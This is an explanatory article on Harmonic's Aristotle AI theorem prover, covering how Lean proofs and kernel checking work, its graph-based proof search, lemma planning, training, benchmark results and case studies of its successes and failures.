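# Aristotle, Harmonic's AI theorem prover: how it works and what its proofs guarantee

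## What Aristotle is and how a Lean proof works

Aristotle is an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev founded Harmonic, which makes Aristotle, in 2023, according to the Stony Brook University event notice *The Future of Formal Mathematics is Here*. Tenev also runs the brokerage Robinhood. Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026) puts Harmonic's value at $1.45 billion.

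Harmonic's main public result dates from July 2025, when Aristotle produced machine-checked solutions to five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. The technical report *Aristotle* (Achim, Best, Bietti and colleagues, October 2025) describes the version that did this. It covers the system's design and training, the olympiad run, and some results from outside contests, including theorems that Lean's standard mathematical library lacked. In the report, a problem counts as solved only when the system has produced a Lean proof with no step left open. A separate program handles geometry problems, and a machine must verify those solutions too.

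Aristotle has three subsystems. A proof search takes a Lean file with gaps and tries to fill every gap, step by step. A lemma generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, breaks it into lemmas (small intermediate results) and translates their statements into Lean for the search to prove. A geometry solver, built around a deduction engine called Yuclid, handles plane geometry outside Lean.

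### A small proof, step by step

Harmonic's September 2025 engineering post, *Running Lean at Scale*, contains a short proof that if x = 2 or x = −2, then x · x = 4.

A Lean theorem consists of a statement followed by a proof, separated by `:=`. The statement here introduces an integer, `x : ℤ`, then an assumption labeled `h`, `x = 2 ∨ x = -2` (∨ means "or"), and finally the claim, `x * x = 4`. Lean checks the proof only against the statement. If the author had left out the case x = −2 by mistake, a correct proof would still pass, but it would establish a weaker theorem than the author meant.

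The proof itself is a series of tactics, commands that each perform a step. Between any two tactics there is a proof state, which consists of the variables and facts available at that point together with the goals, the statements that remain to be proved. A tactic replaces a goal with zero or more new goals. This example needs five of them:

- `rcases` splits the "or" in the assumption into two cases, so one goal becomes two.
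- `rw` rewrites the goal with an equation that is already available.
- `rfl` closes an equation whose two sides compute to the same value.
- `have` states an intermediate result, which then needs its own proof.
- `exact` closes a goal with a fact that matches it.

| Tactic | Facts available afterwards | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | x = 2 or x = −2 | x · x = 4 |
| `rcases`, first case | x = 2 | x · x = 4 |
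| `rw` | x = 2 | 2 · 2 = 4 |
| `rfl` | | none, so the case is closed |
| `rcases`, second case | x = −2 | x · x = 4 |
| `have` | x = −2; (−2) · (−2) = 4 | x · x = 4 |
| `rw` | x = −2; (−2) · (−2) = 4 | (−2) · (−2) = 4 |
| `exact` | | none, so the case is closed |

Both cases close, but the proof is incomplete because it uses `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof of (−2) · (−2) = 4 should be. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025), an introduction to Lean for programmers, shows the effect with the theorem 2 = 2. When `sorry` is the whole proof, the goal disappears from the editor's display. The same would happen with 2 = 3. Lean does record the gap, because any theorem that depends on a `sorry` also depends on an axiom named `sorryAx`, and a user can ask Lean to list a theorem's axioms. Achim and colleagues rule out proofs that depend on `sorryAx`.

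A `sorry` marks where Aristotle must supply a proof. Aristotle starts from the proof state at that point, which here has the single goal (−2) · (−2) = 4, and searches for a sequence of tactics that leaves no goals. It may try several tactics at the same state, and one tactic may produce several new states, so the attempts form a tree whose nodes are states and whose edges are tactics.

Substantial proofs also draw on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Harmonic's *One month in*, an early progress post, includes Aristotle's proof of a problem from the 2001 olympiad. One step needs a standard fact about primes: if p is prime and n divides pb, then either p divides n or n divides b. Aristotle's proof calls `exact?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem matching the goal, instead of deriving this fact.

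The last piece is the kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a finished proof is valid. Tactics are programs, some of them large, and they may have bugs. But each tactic produces a fully explicit piece of proof, which the kernel checks against the rules of Lean's logic. This check is the same whoever or whatever chose the tactics, so even an unreliable language model can be useful for writing proofs. Achim and colleagues explain that when Aristotle's search succeeds, the system writes the proof out as a self-contained Lean file and runs the whole file through Lean again. This final run looks for kernel errors, lists the axioms in use and identifies which lemmas the proof needed. Harmonic also added stricter checks on the output of individual tactics, so that some errors are caught during the search rather than at its end.

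### Running Lean on many machines

Aristotle communicates with Lean through a program that Harmonic calls the REPL, after the "read-eval-print loop" in which programmers type a command and see its result. Harmonic lists four basic operations:

- Run code: takes a Lean file and returns a state for each incomplete proof in it.
- Run tactic: takes a state and returns the states that result, possibly none.
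- Export state: turns a state into data that can leave the process.
- Import state: loads such data into another REPL process.

The first two are enough for a search on one computer. Running the file from the example returns a single state, at the `sorry`. Applying a tactic that multiplies out the left-hand side then returns an empty set, which means the gap is filled. Export and import let separate processes, possibly on different machines, explore different branches of the search tree.

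Harmonic needed several attempts to make this work at scale. The first networked version left each exported state on the machine that created it, so every later request about that state had to go to that machine. Some machines sat idle while others had a backlog. Harmonic also rents "preemptible" machines, the cheapest kind, which the cloud provider can take back at any time. Worse, whenever a machine disappeared or a connection dropped, the client lost its place.

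The solution was to make each request self-contained. State files compress to about 8% of their original size, which is small enough to send back to the client. The client then attaches the state to its next request, so any machine can apply any tactic to any state. In the version Harmonic ran during the olympiad, a central router sent each request to a machine with a free processor, and requests waited in a single queue when none was free. If a machine became unavailable during a job, the router sent the same request to another.

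The length of that queue also determines how many machines to rent. Suppose that $B$ machines finished $R$ requests in the past minute, so that each handles $P = R/B$ a minute, and that $L$ requests are waiting. If $L$ is at least $R$, a script sets the minimum number of machines to

$$\frac{R + L/C}{P}$$

where $C$ is the time allowed for clearing the queue, by default five minutes. With 100 machines, 10,000 requests finished and 20,000 waiting, the answer is (10,000 + 4,000) / 100, or 140 machines. Growing from 1 to 100 units of capacity had taken two hours under the earlier designs and took ten minutes under this one.

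Harmonic says that for a while during the 2025 olympiad, nearly 500,000 CPUs were running Lean at once, at 95–100% utilization. These CPUs checked tactics proposed by a language model, which runs on separate graphics chips not included in that figure.

### Versions and benchmark scores

Aristotle's first published scores date from 2024 and are for MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from school competitions and from high-school and undergraduate courses, all stated in formal language. Harmonic reported in its launch post that the system scored 83% when it could call outside algebra software and 63% when it worked in Lean alone. A month later Harmonic reported 90%. By then it had corrected many faulty statements in the benchmark, including some whose Lean versions had become trivial or impossible to prove, and had re-split the problems into 392 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for testing.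 The corrections were worth making, but because of them the 90% can't be compared directly with other systems' scores on the original set. If the 90% refers to the 48 test problems, Aristotle solved 43 of them.

Harmonic then announced the olympiad result and a test version of an iPhone app on 28 July 2025, in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*. The technical report came out in October, and Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* describes it as the company's first.

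Aristotle had a waiting list until January 2026. On 10 January, Sharpe (2026) reported in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, a discussion thread among Lean users, that anyone could now sign up. Sharpe found Aristotle faster than a self-described Lean novice at filling in `sorry`s, but wordy. It used several nested steps to prove that the entropy function is continuous, which can be done in two short lines. Another user, Timothy Chow, got back a file with no `sorry` because the whole theorem, including its statement, was missing. Chow later suspected that the wrong file had been uploaded, and a second attempt worked. The absence of a `sorry` is little evidence that a theorem has been proved unless the file still contains the original statement.

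In March 2026 Harmonic released Aristotle Agent, which takes problems in plain English and can work for up to 24 hours without help. The company claimed that the agent ranked first on ProofBench, 15% ahead of the nearest competitor. ProofBench is a test by the evaluation firm Vals AI, with 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level. Experts wrote the formal statements of the problems, and a proof scores only if it passes Lean's check.

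Aristotle has since lost that lead. It ranked fourteenth, with 86%, in Vals AI's *ProofBench* ranking of 29 October 2026. Four systems scored 100%: three of Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models and AlephProver, a specialist system from the company Logical Intelligence. Part of the drop may come from changes to the test, since Vals AI warns against comparing current scores with those from earlier revisions. The exact rank deserves little weight, because a score of 86% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the systems ranked twelfth to sixteenth all scored between 83% and 89%.

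The conditions also differed, mostly in Aristotle's favor. It ran on Harmonic's own infrastructure, could not be cut off from the web, and could prove helper lemmas separately, while the language models had no internet access and had to fit everything into one proof. Vals AI found that Aristotle searched the web on 60 of the 100 problems and solved 46 of them, and that it solved all 40 of the others. This doesn't show whether searching helped or hurt, because the system may search when a problem is hard. Aristotle solved one exercise in algebraic geometry by building about 450 lines of supporting theory. According to a note beside the ranking, no language model can solve that exercise, but the note must be out of date because three of them now have perfect scores.

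Harmonic has also turned toward software. Its *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports a score of 96.8% on VERINA, a benchmark with 189 formal specifications of what programs should do. Aristotle proved 160 of them and showed 23 to be false, and both count as resolved in the score. On 27 October 2026, the company opened a self-service version that checks C programs and Verilog chip designs, according to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware*. The product's front page is now titled *The AI agent that proves software correct*.

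Harmonic does not appear to have published the architecture of any version after the olympiad system. Its current product page, *Aristotle*, gives only an outline, in which AI proposes each step, Lean's kernel checks it, and the search tries another approach if the kernel rejects it. In February 2026, both founders discussed tree search, lemma guessing and geometry modules on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Mathematical Superintelligence*, 2026), but they described these as parts of the system that had reached gold-medal level. It is unclear whether Aristotle Agent or the code checker still uses all three.

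## How Aristotle searches for a proof

The 2025 olympiad version of Aristotle fills each `sorry` using a search guided by a large language model. The main difficulty is the number of tactics it could try, since a Lean tactic can be almost any piece of text, while a typical chess position allows only a few dozen moves. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier search of this kind and points to a further problem. A bad tactic often leaves a goal that is impossible to prove, whereas a second-rate chess move doesn't necessarily lose the game. The search can waste much of its computing time on such a goal.

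Aristotle searches for a proof using a form of Monte Carlo Tree Search, the method AlphaZero used to master chess, shogi and Go. Each round follows the most promising sequence of steps from the start to a state that the search has not yet expanded. The search then adds some possible next steps, estimates how good the state is, and updates the estimates for every earlier state in the sequence. One language model serves as both the policy, which proposes next steps, and the value function, which estimates how likely it is that the search can find a proof from a given state. The search takes a few proposals for each state at first, and more if it keeps returning to that state.

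### States and actions

An action is a string of text for Lean to run. It may contain one tactic or several, along with comments in ordinary language. A state normally has one goal. If an action leaves two goals, as `rcases` did in the example with x = 2 or x = −2, the search creates two states and works on them separately.

Aristotle keeps all the goals together in one state when any of them contains a metavariable, which is Lean's term for a blank to fill in later. For example, to prove that some even number is greater than 3, a tactic may postpone the choice of number and leave two goals, that ?n is even and that ?n is greater than 3, where ?n is the metavariable. Separate searches could prove the first goal with 2 and the second with 5, which would not prove the claim.

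Lean needs only the current state to run a tactic, but Aristotle's prompt also lists the actions that led to that state. According to Achim and colleagues, this history made the search less likely to loop. It also lets the model pursue a few coherent strategies instead of branching out at every state. The prompt also includes an informal proof if one is available.

### Merging equivalent states

Different sequences of tactics often lead to the same proof state. For example, a proof might simplify the two sides of an equation in either order. Aristotle treats two states as equivalent if they have the same goals, available facts and variable names, and two actions as equivalent if they lead to equivalent states. Merging these duplicates turns the search tree into a graph, in which several paths can lead to one state, so Harmonic calls the method Monte Carlo Graph Search.

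*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020) tested the idea on chess, where players can reach the same opening position through different move orders. A graph stores that position once, so the search can reuse its earlier results. This cut the chess engine's memory use by 30 to 70%, depending on the position.

Merging also has drawbacks. In a tree, the update after each round changes at most the states on one path, but in a graph it may change every state in the worst case. Achim and colleagues saw no slowdown from this in practice. Some tactics also depend on more than the visible state. For example, `aesop`, a general automation tactic, uses hidden global information, so it can behave differently in two states that look the same. Harmonic says it works around such cases but doesn't explain how.

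The graph can also contain loops, and an argument that followed a loop would assume what it was supposed to prove. A finished proof must therefore be a part of the graph without loops. It must contain exactly one successful action for each of its states, and every state that action produces. The graph may contain several proofs of the same theorem. After the search ends, Aristotle looks for shorter ones, for example by skipping unnecessary steps, and cleans up the code.

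### Choosing an action, then a goal

To prove a state, the search needs only one successful action, but an action succeeds only if the search proves every state that results from it. Computer scientists call this an AND/OR structure. It resembles a two-player game in which the prover picks an action, the opponent picks the resulting state that is hardest to prove, and the prover wins only if it can prove that state.

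Aristotle's search likewise selects the most promising action and then turns to the hardest goal that action creates. Suppose an action creates two goals, one with an estimated 90% chance of a proof and the other with 20%. If the second goal turns out to be false, any work on the first is wasted, so it makes sense to start with the second. The search picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of its value, and then the goal with the lowest lower confidence bound, a pessimistic estimate. Goals that the search has barely examined can have a low pessimistic estimate just because little is known about them, so the search explores them too.

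Lample and colleagues' search instead works on all the goals of an action at once and multiplies their estimated chances, which would give 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 here. Multiplying them assumes that the goals are independent.

The usual optimistic estimate for an action in AlphaZero-style search is the PUCT score (Predictor Upper Confidence bound applied to Trees):

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

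Here $Q$ is the average value of the attempts that have gone through the action. $P$ is the policy's prior, the share of weight it gives the action before any search. $N$ is the number of times the search has tried any action from this state, and $n$ is the number of times it has tried this one. The constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for an action that has a high prior but has seldom been tried, and it shrinks as $n$ grows.

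Harmonic has not published the variant of this formula that Aristotle uses, so the following example uses the standard version. In the example, $c = 1$ and the search has tried three actions from the same state, for a total of nine tries.

| Action | P | n | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

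The search chooses B, although the policy gives A a higher probability. If the new attempt returns a value of only 0.10, B's average falls to 0.30 and its score to 0.54. A's score rises slightly, to 0.57, because the state now has ten visits, so the search goes back to A.

Aristotle estimates the prior $P$ by sampling actions from the language model, merging those that have the same effect and counting them. If six samples out of ten lead to the same new state, $P$ is 0.6. Harmonic doesn't take $P$ directly from the probability the model assigns to each string of text, because the same mathematical step can be written in many ways, with different spacing, comments or equivalent tactics. Each version receives only a fraction of the step's total probability, so a step that can be written in many ways would look less likely than it is.

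### Disproving false goals

Some of the goals that come up during a search are false. For every state with a single goal, Aristotle adds a branch for the goal's logical negation, and the search can devote part of its effort to proving it. If the negation is proved, the search can drop the original goal. When the false goal is the theorem that a user submitted, the disproof is itself a useful result.

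Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of the Lean version of *Analysis I*, a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. Aristotle disproved four of the exercises and proved all the others. One of the four concerns Newton's approximation, the fact that a function with a derivative looks almost like a straight line close up. The exercise claimed that a function $f$ has derivative $L$ at $x_0$ exactly when, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that all $x$ in the domain within $\delta$ of $x_0$ satisfy

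$$|f(x) - f(x_0) - L(x - x_0)| < \varepsilon\,|x - x_0|.$$

The point $x = x_0$ is within $\delta$ of $x_0$, and both sides of the inequality are zero there, so the condition requires 0 < 0, which is false. Aristotle's counterexample is the zero function, whose derivative at 0 is 0 even though the condition fails. Replacing < with ≤ fixes the problem.

The other three errors are similarly small:

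- A formula for the derivative of (x − 2)/(x − 1) lacked the condition that x is not 1.
- An exercise claimed that 3 is not an isolated point of the set made up of the interval from 1 to 2 and the point 3. It is isolated, since the set has no other point within a distance of 1/2.
- A claim about the least upper bound of a bounded set overlooked the empty set.

In two further exercises, Aristotle found proofs that did not need one of the stated hypotheses. One exercise, on finite unions of closed sets, assumed there was at least one set, but the theorem also holds when there are none. The other, which shows that no point can be both a limit point and an isolated point of a set, unnecessarily assumed that the point was adherent to the set (had points of the set arbitrarily close to it). The project has since corrected the four errors and removed both hypotheses. The corrections were to the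 Lean files, so they don't show that the printed book has the same mistakes.

### Hidden reasoning and comments

Before proposing an action, Aristotle's model generates a hidden chain of thought, whose length varies with the goal. This reasoning is not available at later steps, but the comments inside an action stay in the prompt's history, so the model can use them to record what it is trying to do.

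Early in training, Harmonic forced the model to write comments in its proofs. The model kept writing them after Harmonic stopped forcing it to, and Achim and colleagues conclude that comments help the search. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The model was training on its own successful proofs, which already contained comments, so it could have kept writing them even if they helped little. A comparison with a model trained without comments would show whether they help.

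### Training

Harmonic starts with a pretrained language model and trains it by expert iteration. Because the search can try many steps and backtrack, it finds proofs that the model would rarely write in a single attempt. Lean checks these proofs, so no human has to grade them. The model then trains on them and gets better at guiding the next round of search.

Training Aristotle requires far more formal statements than people have written. Harmonic uses AI to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean, and judges the translations partly by the error messages from Lean's REPL. Google DeepMind also used AI translation to train AlphaProof, which, together with a geometry program, earned a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind turned about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical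 reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). A wrong translation can still be useful, because the system can try to prove or disprove it.

Harmonic filters out trivial proofs before training the policy. If a problem comes with an informal proof, a judge model also removes formal proofs that do not follow the informal one. Harmonic creates more training examples by presenting the proof of any goal inside a larger proof as if that goal had been the main theorem.

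The value function is trained on positive examples, which are states inside successful proofs, and negative examples, which are nearby states that the search disproved or failed to prove after a lot of effort. Because a true but difficult goal can end up among the negatives, the value function estimates what the search can prove, which isn't quite the same as what is true.

For the hardest problems, the model continues training while Aristotle searches for a proof, which is called test-time training. The system repeatedly attempts the main problem and lemmas that might help with it. If the problem is still open, Harmonic retrains the model on data from those attempts and the system tries again. A technique that worked on one lemma can then help with another. Test-time training also helps with unfamiliar definitions that have few ready-made theorems, because the model learns which chains of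 basic steps tend to work.

### Evidence that more computation helps

*Aristotle* lists favorable scaling among Harmonic's main contributions, meaning that the system improves with more computation, but the technical report contains no scaling curve. The report also says that test-time training solved difficult problems that the base model could not solve with the same search budget. That budget excludes the computation used for retraining, which the report does not give. The report also contains no ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the drop in performance, so how much any single part of the design contributed is unknown.

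The best published evidence on how much extra computation helps comes from AlphaProof, whose search has the same AND/OR structure and also judges a set of goals by the hardest one. Hubert and colleagues tested it on past olympiad problems outside geometry. With two minutes per problem on one of Google's TPU chips, it solved 33.2%. With 12 hours, or 360 times as much computation, it solved 43.7%. Test-time training, which used 500 TPU-days per problem, raised the figure to 58.3% and accounted for most of the total improvement.

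These results make Harmonic's claims more believable but don't test them directly. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter model is small, and its test-time training uses millions of generated variants of the target problem. Aristotle learns from attempts at the problem itself and at related lemmas, so the two methods could scale quite differently.

### Steps or whole proofs

Seed-Prover, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance, reached the same olympiad score with a different method. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes an entire Lean proof, starting with a set of lemmas. Lean checks the proof, and the model revises it using the errors, keeping any lemmas that Lean has accepted. On the hardest problems, the system first proposes about 5,000 conjectures, tries to prove or disprove each one, and saves the proved ones for later use. Seed-Prover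 solved four of the six 2025 problems by the organizers' deadline and a fifth afterwards.

ByteDance's team argues that working tactic by tactic is too fine-grained for high-level reasoning. This objection has some force against a small model that is given only the current goal, but less against Aristotle, because an action can contain several tactics, the model reasons at length before choosing an action, and a separate system supplies lemmas. Searching step by step also lets Lean reject a bad step at once, before the model has built a long proof on it.

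Revision matters a great deal when a system generates whole proofs. Seed-Prover proved one problem from the 2022 olympiad with a budget equivalent to 64 to 256 complete proofs when it could revise its work using Lean's feedback, but needed a budget of 8,192 when it could not.

ByteDance soon adopted an intermediate approach. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) presents an agent that submits one lemma at a time, on the grounds that step-by-step provers call Lean too often and whole-proof models too rarely. The new agent alone solved 359 of 660 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, against 331 for the previous system at its medium setting. A larger workflow that also drafts informal proofs and splits them into lemmas solved 88%. The training also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to lemma-sized steps alone. Still, the two designs have become more alike, and step size now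 looks less important than it did in July 2025.

### Is a specialized search still needed?

In August 2026, dozens of AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents ran on a general-purpose model from Anthropic rather than a dedicated theorem prover. In 11 days they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines.

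The first attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that stores theorem statements separately from their proofs. According to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), simply asking many agents to fill in `sorry`s fails because they interfere with one another's edits, and a change in one file can force Lean to recompile many others. On Prove2Me, an agent can prove a theorem assuming certain smaller theorems, which other agents can work on. Agents can also submit disproofs.

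This is much like Aristotle's graph, with the AND/OR structure applied to theorems instead of tactics. A theorem on Prove2Me needs only one successful proof, but that proof is complete only when all the theorems it relies on have proofs too. The agents choose the next step by consulting the shared graph and using their own judgment, with occasional directions from a human, instead of following a fixed formula.

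The Fermat project shows that even an enormous formalization doesn't require a specialized tactic search. It is weaker evidence about finding new proofs, because the agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's argument. The run also took a lot of computation, using about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem proved.

*LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for formalizing research papers, provides a more direct comparison. Its developers gave two papers to the 2026 Aristotle service. On the first, Aristotle worked for over 40 hours and left two gaps, both in the deepest parts of the argument. On the second, it returned a 24-line file whose only theorem was left unproved with `sorry`. LeanMarathon completed both. The developers were comparing Aristotle with their own system, and the service may differ from the 2025 design, but the result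 is consistent with the ProofBench ranking, where general-purpose models have overtaken Aristotle. Coordination clearly mattered as well, since an earlier version of LeanMarathon's software had stalled with 26 gaps.

A specialized search could still be useful as a tool that agents call for small goals, if it proves them at lower cost than a general model does. Achim and colleagues already describe Aristotle's search as suitable for use inside a larger reasoning process, and work on such methods continues, for example in *LEVER* (2026), which covers cost-aware search over AND/OR graphs. The case for a specialized search now depends on that saving, which is still unmeasured in the Fermat run and the LeanMarathon test because neither compares the two approaches at equal cost.

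## Lemmas, geometry and the 2025 Olympiad test

Aristotle's search can prove some olympiad problems by itself. For harder ones, the system plans a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, then gives the search a series of smaller statements to prove.

### From an informal proof to Lean lemmas

The technical report, *Aristotle*, describes this planning as a series of requests to a language model, with feedback from Lean:

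1. The model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It reorganizes the proof into a sequence of lemmas that build on each other, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. The REPL runs the translated statements, and the model uses any error messages to correct them.
5. The search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem, using the lemmas it has already proved.
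6. If the theorem is still unproved, the model gets the list back with each lemma marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones, which go through translation, correction and search again.

Each request to the model consists of several calls, so the model can review and edit its first answer. Lean's error messages flag badly formed statements, but Lean accepts a well-formed statement even if it is false or irrelevant to the proof.

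An attempt can fail because its strategy doesn't work, or because some lemmas in a sound strategy are still too hard for the search. The revision prompt includes an instruction for the model to consider both possibilities.

### The lemmas for Problem 3

In Problem 3 of the 2025 olympiad, a function f from the positive integers to the positive integers is "bonza" if f(a) divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function and every n, and the answer is 4.

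Aristotle's solution uses a set S that the problem doesn't mention: the primes p for which f(p) > 1. The Lean file that Harmonic published proves several short lemmas about bonza functions, including these:

- f(n) divides $n^n$. (To see this, set a and b both equal to n.)
- If p is in S, then f(b) and b leave the same remainder on division by p, for every b.
- If a prime q is not in S, then f(q) = 1, so q leaves remainder 1 on division by every prime in S.
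- If S is finite and not empty, it contains only the number 2.
- If S contains only 2, then f(n) = 1 for odd n > 1. For even n, f(n) is a power of 2 and is at most $2^{k+2}$, where $2^k$ is the highest power of 2 that divides n.

The lemma about finite sets has a proof by contradiction. Let M be the product of the primes in S, and suppose that M is greater than 2. Some prime q divides M − 1. This q can't be in S, because every prime in S divides M. So q leaves remainder 1 on division by M, which is impossible because q is greater than 1 and smaller than M.

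The bound f(n) ≤ 4n now follows. If S contains only 2, then f(n) is at most $4 \cdot 2^k$, which is at most 4n. If S is empty, f(n) is always 1. If S is infinite, then infinitely many primes divide f(b) − b, so f(b) = b. To show that no constant below 4 works, Aristotle used the function that equals 1 at odd numbers, 16 at multiples of 4 and 4 at all other even numbers. This function is bonza, and $f(4) = 16 = 4 \cdot 4$.

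Most lemmas in the file have an informal statement above them as a comment, and the proofs contain further comments. According to the technical report's discussion of Problem 4, such comments give a corrected informal account of the proof. However, Lean ignores comments, so they can be wrong. In the proof about primes outside S, a comment justifies f(q) = 1 by citing a lemma that applies only when S = {2}, which is not known at that point. The proof is still correct because the Lean code derives f(q) = 1 from the definition of S instead.

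### Repairing an argument in Problem 4

Problem 4 concerns infinite sequences of positive integers in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term. (A proper divisor is any divisor except the number itself.) Every term must have at least three proper divisors. If the first term is 72, the next is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78, then 39 + 26 + 13 = 78, so the sequence stays at 78 forever. If the first term is 10, the next two are 8 and 7, and the sequence can't continue because 7 has only one proper divisor.

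In one informal proof, Aristotle wrote that once a term is smaller than the previous one, the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing", and that an infinite sequence can do this only if it eventually becomes constant. The first mistake is that one drop doesn't guarantee another. The second is confusing a strictly decreasing sequence with one that never increases. A strictly decreasing sequence of positive integers never becomes constant, and it has to end because it runs out of smaller integers.

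In Lean, "less than" and "at most" are different relations, and a claim about all later terms needs its own proof. Aristotle's final proof keeps the main idea of the informal version and fills in the missing steps. The technical report doesn't show at which stage the system made the repair.

### What a wrong translation costs

The pipeline can tolerate wrong lemmas because Lean checks the final proof against the main theorem. The search can't prove a false translated lemma, and the final proof doesn't need a true but irrelevant one. A translated lemma can even be useful when its meaning differs from the informal version. The main drawback of wrong lemmas is wasted effort.

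*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes the formalization of a theorem about plasma. Ilin supervised the work, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote the Lean statements, and the 2026 Aristotle service proved many of the lemmas.

| Outcome | Submissions | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 111 | 9 minutes |
| Disproved | 28 | 29 minutes |
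| Returned with `sorry` | 66 | 5.6 hours |
| Failed or never started | 15 | not given |

A false lemma took up fairly little time if Aristotle could disprove it, and Ilin considers the disproofs arguably more valuable than the proofs because they exposed errors early. The time-consuming submissions were those that Aristotle could neither prove nor disprove. Some of these may have been true but difficult, so the figures don't show how much time went to mistranslations.

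Errors do more damage when other lemmas depend on the faulty one. In the largest run of the multi-agent system *LeanMarathon*, the agents recorded 32 problem areas. In 26, the Lean version had departed from a sound argument, and in the other six the original paper had a gap. One faulty lemma had conditions so weak that a trivial example met them. During the run, changes to statements forced the system to discard 12 finished proofs.

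A mistranslated main theorem is a more serious problem, because Lean then certifies a theorem that nobody meant to prove. Ilin's main theorem was supposed to assume that certain functions were infinitely differentiable, but the Lean condition meant "analytic", a stronger property that requires a function to equal its own power series near every point. This stronger assumption made the theorem weaker than intended. Ilin and the AI tools missed the error during ten days of work, and Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain Mathlib, spotted it after the announcement. The corrected theorem assumes only two or three derivatives.

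Definitions that appear in the main theorem carry the same risk. Problem 5 is about a game, and its formal statement includes definitions of a valid move and a winning strategy. A mistake in either could change what Aristotle proved. By contrast, a mistake in the definition of S in Problem 3 could make the proof fail but could not change the result, because S appears only in the proof.

### The Grasshopper problem

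In Problem 6 of the 2009 olympiad, a grasshopper starts at 0 and makes n jumps to the right, with lengths that are n different positive integers. There are n − 1 forbidden points, and the grasshopper's finishing point is not one of them. The task is to prove that some order of the jumps avoids every forbidden point. The average score was 0.168 out of 7.

In *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lau (2026) gave the Aristotle service the problem in English, with a list of requirements for the proof but no formal statement or solution. Aristotle wrote the Lean statement, chose a strategy and proved four lemmas. Its statement was slightly more general than the original because it also allowed fewer than n − 1 forbidden points. After about eight hours, the main theorem still had a `sorry` in place of its proof.

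People often do more of the planning themselves. *How I use Aristotle* (Monticone, 2026) describes a workflow for a project on the prime number theorem. The project's files already contain formal statements, often with an informal proof or hint, and a script sends them to Aristotle with one `sorry` to fill at a time. This leaves much less for Aristotle to plan.

Aristotle's strategy for the Grasshopper problem is to score each order of the jumps by the sum of its landing points that are not forbidden, and then take an order with the highest score. Swapping two neighboring jumps changes only the landing point between them. If that point is forbidden, the new point must be forbidden too, because otherwise the swap would raise the score. The four lemmas establish these facts. According to Aristotle's summary, the missing step was to show that they force at least n points to be forbidden, which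 would be a contradiction. Lau describes this step as a global counting argument that the system did not complete.

Under Lau's definition of the score, the missing step is false. One counterexample has jumps of 1, 3 and 10 and forbidden points at 3 and 10.

| Order of jumps | Landing points | Forbidden point hit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 10 | 1, 4, 14 | none | 19 |
| 1, 10, 3 | 1, 11, 14 | none | 26 |
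| 3, 1, 10 | 3, 4, 14 | 3 | 18 |
| 3, 10, 1 | 3, 13, 14 | 3 | 27 |
| 10, 1, 3 | 10, 11, 14 | 10 | 25 |
| 10, 3, 1 | 10, 13, 14 | 10 | 27 |

Both of the highest-scoring orders hit a forbidden point. Swapping their first two jumps moves the first landing point between 3 and 10, as the lemmas imply. This accounts for only two forbidden points, but the contradiction needs three. Breaking the argument into smaller lemmas would not have helped, because the strategy was wrong.

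Aristotle never wrote the counting step as a separate Lean lemma. If it had, the search could have tried to disprove it and might have found a small counterexample like this one. Lau's study covers one run on one problem, so it doesn't show how often this kind of failure occurs.

### How Yuclid solves geometry problems

Harmonic based its geometry solver on Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* that geometry proofs are especially hard to translate into a form that machines can check, which leaves little training data. AlphaGeometry instead learned from millions of artificial theorems and proofs. It combines a language model with a deduction engine, and Yuclid is Harmonic's version of that engine.

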